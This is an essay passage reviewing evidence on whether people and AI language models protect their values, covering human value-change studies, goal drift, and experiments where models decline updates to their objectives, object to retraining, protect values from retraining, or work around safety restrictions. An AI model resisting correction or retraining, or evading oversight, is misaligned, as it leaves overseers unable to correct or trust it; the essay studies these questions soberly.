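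Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories of their past selves. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues could partly answer this by comparing their results with those of 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The measured change was close to what people in their own study remembered, and larger than what people predicted. They had no such check for values. If adults' values change as little as the American surveys suggest, the people who predicted little change in their values may have been right.

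These results contain little evidence that people knowingly let their values drift. People who underestimate how much they will change have no reason to resist, and if their estimates are accurate, there is little change to resist.

Bostrom offers other explanations for why people seem happy to let their values change. People often don't know exactly what their values are, and they want to correct their beliefs about those values as they learn about themselves. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to paint may have discovered what they cared about all along. People also have conflicting goals, and may change some to reduce the conflict.

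Bostrom's hardest case is someone who decides to have a child while foreseeing that this will change their final goals. They may not especially like children, but predict that they will come to love their own child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to be the kind of person who cares about someone else in this way, or may want the experience and social role of being a parent, which they can't have without the change. In both cases, the change serves a goal they have now. Some people may also approve of moral change in general. In *College and the "Culture War"*, Americans with degrees were more likely than others to agree that morals should change as societies progress.

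Bostrom's explanation is plausible, but it could be made to fit any choice. If a person resists a change, we can say they are protecting their goals, and if they accept it, we can suppose they had some further goal that the change serves. To test the explanation, we would need evidence of what the person wanted other than the choice itself.

When people expect their values to come under pressure, they sometimes take precautions. Someone who takes religious vows makes it harder to leave and usually joins a community that will hold them to their promise. Parents who want their children to share their faith may choose a school that teaches it. But these precautions are weak. A vow can't stop anyone from losing their faith, though it may affect what they do afterward. Parents have limited influence too. About 70 percent of the young people in the Romanian study supported a different party from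 their father, and going to university raised the probability of doing so by about 22 percentage points. Some parents would be glad of this, because they want their children to think for themselves. Parents have never had a reliable way to permanently set their children's values, so we don't know how many would use one.

### What follows for AI

If Bostrom is right about why people change, the drift in human values doesn't contradict the prediction that a capable AI will protect its goals. Most of the reasons humans have for letting their goals change would not apply to an AI that knew its goals, could predict how a modification would affect them and controlled its own code. An AI with vague or conflicting goals might drift as people do, or it might make its goals clear and consistent and then protect them, much as Omohundro expected a self-improving system to repair inconsistent preferences.

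An AI that protects its goals would also protect any mistakes its makers built into them. Public support for banning interracial marriage probably fell partly because older people who favored a ban died. But an AI does not have to die, and it can make copies of itself with the same goals. This could lead to value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and can no longer be revised. Those values might be the AI's own, or those of a group of people who use AIs to enforce them.

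To produce lock-in, an AI would need both goal-content integrity and enough power to stop everyone else from changing course. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a superintelligent agent that has no significant rivals and could decide global policy by itself. Even a singleton would have to keep its goals intact through many upgrades, and the results on self-modification don't guarantee that it could. So the human evidence shows how much moral change has depended on generational replacement, which makes lock-in easier to imagine, but it doesn't establish how likely lock-in is.

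One could instead take human history as evidence that intelligent beings revise their goals for the better. People know far more than they did a few centuries ago, and many cruel practices have lost support. Perhaps a superintelligence would continue this progress and reject a bad goal its makers gave it.

The evidence that intelligence improves values is weak. Education has modest effects on values that don't all point the same way, countries' values have moved apart, and adults' values become more stable even as they keep learning. Improvement is also hard to recognize, because we judge past values by the ones we have now. Quoidbach and colleagues note that most people consider their own values admirable, and a society whose values had become terrible would probably also think it had made progress. Moral progress can still be real, and the end of support for banning interracial marriage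 is a good candidate. But people's approval of the values they now hold is poor evidence that intelligence improved those values.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is another reason not to assume that a superintelligence would acquire the values we associate with wisdom in people, such as benevolence, humility and scientific curiosity. He thinks its designers might be able to give it such values deliberately, but that it would probably be technically easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

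On a more pessimistic reading of the same evidence, an AI with good values might lose them. People's values change most in youth, when their circumstances are also changing quickly, and an AI could go through more changes in a year than a person does in a lifetime. The stability of adults' values is reassuring only if the AI has whatever makes them stable.

An AI could defend its goals, as predicted, and still drift, because an agent can resist the changes it notices and miss the others. Tětek and his colleagues showed that even a nearly perfect agent may accept modifications that eventually ruin its performance. An AI could therefore resist its makers' attempts to correct its goals while those goals slowly changed without either noticing. This would be worse than either problem alone, since the makers could not rely on the AI's original values or easily replace the new ones.

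All these inferences rely on a single species. Bostrom points out that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but that their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. If evolution made young people's values adaptable to help them fit into the groups they were born into, there is no reason to expect the same of an AI with a different origin. The human evidence would apply most directly to a digital copy of a human brain. Bostrom thinks such a copy might inherit the original's motivations, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Current AI systems learn from human writing but are not copies of human brains, so researchers have to test how closely they resemble people in this respect.

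## Do present AI systems protect their values?

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first to predict text and then to behave like a particular kind of assistant. Whatever values a model has come from this training. It has no written utility function, so researchers have to infer its values from what it writes and does.

Discussions of whether these models protect their values often confuse four observations:

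- Training changes a model's values.
- A model's goal drifts during a long task.
- A model says it would rather keep its values.
- A model acts to prevent a change in its values.

A test of whether a model protects its values has to look at what it says or does about a possible change to them. Retraining a model that has no opportunity to object doesn't show whether it would have objected. And a model that loses track of its instructions may never have had a reason to protect them.

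### Changes from training and self-improvement

Developers can change a model's values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) retrained a language model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, and the new preferences carried over to situations outside the training data.

Some agents also change themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent that takes notes on its past work and consults them in later tasks. At first it refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of note-taking on ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Nobody had retrained the underlying model, so it presumably still had what training had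 taught it about harmful code, but the agent acted on that training less often when it could consult its notes.

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained on problems the models themselves made up, and all of them became less safe. The decline was gradual in two models that the researchers checked every ten steps. In another experiment, the researchers gave leading models invented records of past customer service, sales, medical and financial work. In more than 60 percent of cases, the models copied whatever had earned good ratings before, even when it was bad for the user or the business. One agent offered refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them.

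These agents did nothing to stop their own decline, but the procedures did not require them to predict how an update would affect their values or allow them to reject it. Their inaction is therefore weak evidence against goal-content integrity. The results show that self-improvement can damage an agent's values when neither the agent nor anyone else checks for this.

### Drift during a task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage an investment fund in a simulation. They gave each model a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. The models then read news stories and emails that encouraged them to pursue profit instead, but contained no instruction to change the goal. A model that put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60 percent with it had a drift score of 0.2.

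All four models drifted to some degree. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simply worded instruction to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with an instruction to minimize emissions. The models drifted much less when told more firmly that this was their only goal. The best of them, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in the hardest setting.

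In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation with newer models, and every model they tested stuck to its goal for all 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had these models take over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment.

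One of their tests produced what looks like goal protection. A model pursued profit for 15 rounds, then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these models had ignored the new instructions or failed to notice them. Failure to notice seems more likely, because the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched. If the model had been protecting its goal, more reasoning should have made it better at doing so.

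It's also doubtful that making money for an imaginary fund was ever a final goal of these models. They may have pursued it because they were instructed to. If so, dropping it when the context seems to call for something else is a mistake about an instrumental goal. Drift experiments are still useful, since an agent that can't keep a goal for an afternoon is unlikely to protect one for years. Menon and colleagues add that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct.

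### What models say about changing their values

Mazeika and colleagues measured how models rank future changes to their own preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and used the choices to estimate each model's utility for each outcome. Suppose a model's utility is 2 for one outcome and 0.5 for another. The researchers then described a future in which the model prefers the second outcome, and had the model compare this future with other outcomes in the same way. The "severity" of this reversal is the difference between the two utilities, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

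After doing this for many pairs, they calculated the correlation between a reversal's severity and the utility the model gave it, which they call the corrigibility score. A low score means the model especially dislikes futures in which its strongest preferences have flipped. Scores fell as models became more capable, as one would expect if smarter agents care more about keeping their goals.

But a correlation shows only which reversals a model rates worse than others. Raising the model's utility for every reversal by the same amount wouldn't change its score, so a model with a low score could still rate most changes as acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

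Hao and Ho (2026) tested this more directly in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They told each of five models that it was checking records for a company, and that a proposed update would replace its objective, or its preferences, with different ones that met the company's requirements equally well. The model could approve or decline the update. Hao and Ho also trained a copy of each model on 1,200 short dialogues in which "I" refers to the model's whole family of past and future versions. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions.

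| Model | Declined a new objective | Declined new preferences | Declined new preferences after the "family" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89% | 92% | 19% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 97% | 100% | 20% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31% | 94% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 98% | 57% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72% | 100% | 51% |

The percentages exclude responses that reached no decision. This matters most for the original gpt-oss, which reached a decision about a new objective only 9 times out of 64 and about new preferences only 12 times.

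At first sight, the middle columns strongly support the prediction. The original models were also less protective of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, than of their values. Between 38 and 64 percent of the time, they declined to have their parameters replaced and every copy deleted. This fits Bostrom's claim that keeping its goals should matter more to a software agent than keeping its present form.

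The models may have declined the update out of ordinary caution, though. The scenario gave no reason for it, and a cautious employee might also decline a pointless change to a working system. In another test, Hao and Ho had the models configure a successor, and the original models gave it their current preferences about 98 percent of the time. But when Muse configured a successor for an unrelated system, it kept that system's preferences at least 85 percent of the time. Muse had no obvious reason to protect those preferences, so it may simply have preferred to leave things as they were.

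The effect of the "family" training is also hard to reconcile with the argument for goal-content integrity. An agent that wants paperclips should protect that goal whatever it takes "I" to mean, because it cares about how many paperclips there will be. If brief training on what "I" means makes a model far more willing to give up its preferences, its earlier refusals probably didn't come from this kind of reasoning.

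The size of some other effects in the paper is uncertain. Hao and Ho report that training models to identify with their preferences increased how often they declined new ones by an average of 24 percentage points. But their results for individual models allow an increase of at most 8 points, because the models already declined at least 92 percent of the time before the training.

### What developers ask for

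Developers decide how their models should respond to correction and train them accordingly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic says Claude should generally put this ahead of its other values when they conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. According to Hao and Ho, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, bars its models from pursuing self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as ends in themselves.

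A model's willingness to accept retraining is hard to interpret. If a model has come to value human oversight for its own sake, accepting a correction serves its current values. Its agreement is then consistent with goal-content integrity, which would predict that the model resists only changes that would make it care less about oversight.

Anthropic also interviews its models about their circumstances before releasing them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model often prioritizes having a say, for example in the development of its successor. Claude Mythos 5.1 most consistently says that it would not consent to training that shapes its reports about itself, according to its *System Card* (2026). *Section 5*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model would not consent to undisclosed changes to its values,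 among other things.

These objections are mostly about how changes happen, and wanting to be consulted about a change doesn't necessarily mean opposing it. None of the three models seems to have objected to every change in its values. A model that wanted only to preserve its values would have little reason to care whether Anthropic told it about a change it could not prevent.

The answers may also come from training. Mythos 5.1 often remarks that it may describe its situation positively only because it was trained to. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a critical review of an earlier model's welfare assessment, concludes that the model appears to have learned to give approved answers. The same doubt applies to objections, because human writing is full of people and fictional robots who don't want anyone to tamper with their minds, and a model could repeat the sentiment without having anything to protect.

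### Do stated preferences guide behavior?

Critics have questioned whether choices between pairs of outcomes reveal values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B. If it would rather save ten people than a famous painting, it should also choose to save twenty people over the painting. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements.

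A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 percent of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6 percent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 percent without reasoning and 74.3 percent with it. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. Even so, these results are evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. They suggest that time to reason matters more than capability.

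Random variation doesn't seem to explain all the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents evidence that models' choices conflict in patterned ways, even when the wording and order of the options stay the same. If a model ranks outcomes differently depending on what it is comparing, it's unclear which ranking it would be protecting.

A model's preferences might also be coherent and still have no influence on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings of outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know what the sponsor had promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome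 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have written better essays, because the judges preferred their work 76.8 percent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard. The models also wrote worse when the prize would fund something harmful, so they did respond to some consequences. But the experiment didn't put any model's own values at stake, and a model might care about those without writing a better essay for a cause it likes. Still, the results show that we can't assume a model will act on a preference just because it states it consistently.

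### What models do

Some models have behaved in ways that would protect their values from retraining. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus did this even though researchers hadn't given it a goal to protect. This is more direct evidence for the prediction than any questionnaire, but it doesn't show how common such behavior is.

Anthropic's monitoring of its recent models in ordinary use found little behavior of this kind. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored, and that the model did so to finish a user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception or attempts to evade oversight. This is only moderately reassuring, because ordinary work rarely gives a model an opportunity to influence its own training, and because Mythos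 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

### Do abler models pursue goals more coherently?

The prediction concerns agents that pursue goals consistently enough to have something to protect. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that we shouldn't assume language models are such agents, because a model has to learn to act like an optimizer as well as what to optimize.

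They measured how much of a model's error is consistent. If a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong answer each time, its error is bias. If its wrong answers are scattered, much of the error is variance. Their measure of incoherence is

variance / (bias² + variance),

which is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues found that on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions but tended to err less consistently on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, they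 improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving toward it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. That would count against the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings a stable goal worth guarding. But their measure covers only errors, and a larger model can make far fewer of them while the remaining ones are more scattered. It also doesn't measure how stable a model's goals are, since a chess player who always wants to win can still lose in a different way every time.

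### How much change is too much?

Carlsmith, a philosopher and co-author of Anthropic's constitution, points out that a paperclip maximizer might not much mind being trained into an agent that wants only blue paperclips. The new agent would waste some resources on blue paint but still make plenty of paperclips. An agent can therefore have a reason to keep its exact goal and still regard a slightly different one as good enough.

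Carlsmith thinks some tolerance of this kind is plausible, since an agent whose goals keep shifting slightly would achieve little if it refused to help any future version of itself with different goals. But the size of the change matters. An animal rights activist who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for the cause might become less sensitive to suffering and still donate the money. If the job left the activist with no concern for animals, taking it would have defeated the purpose.

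Mazeika and colleagues' score takes the size of a change into account, but it doesn't show how large a change would have to be before a model objected. Hao and Ho asked about completely replacing an objective or a set of preferences. A model that declines this might accept a small adjustment, and a round of further training may make only a small adjustment. Many such adjustments could add up to a complete change, as they did for the paperclip maximizer that formed an alliance.
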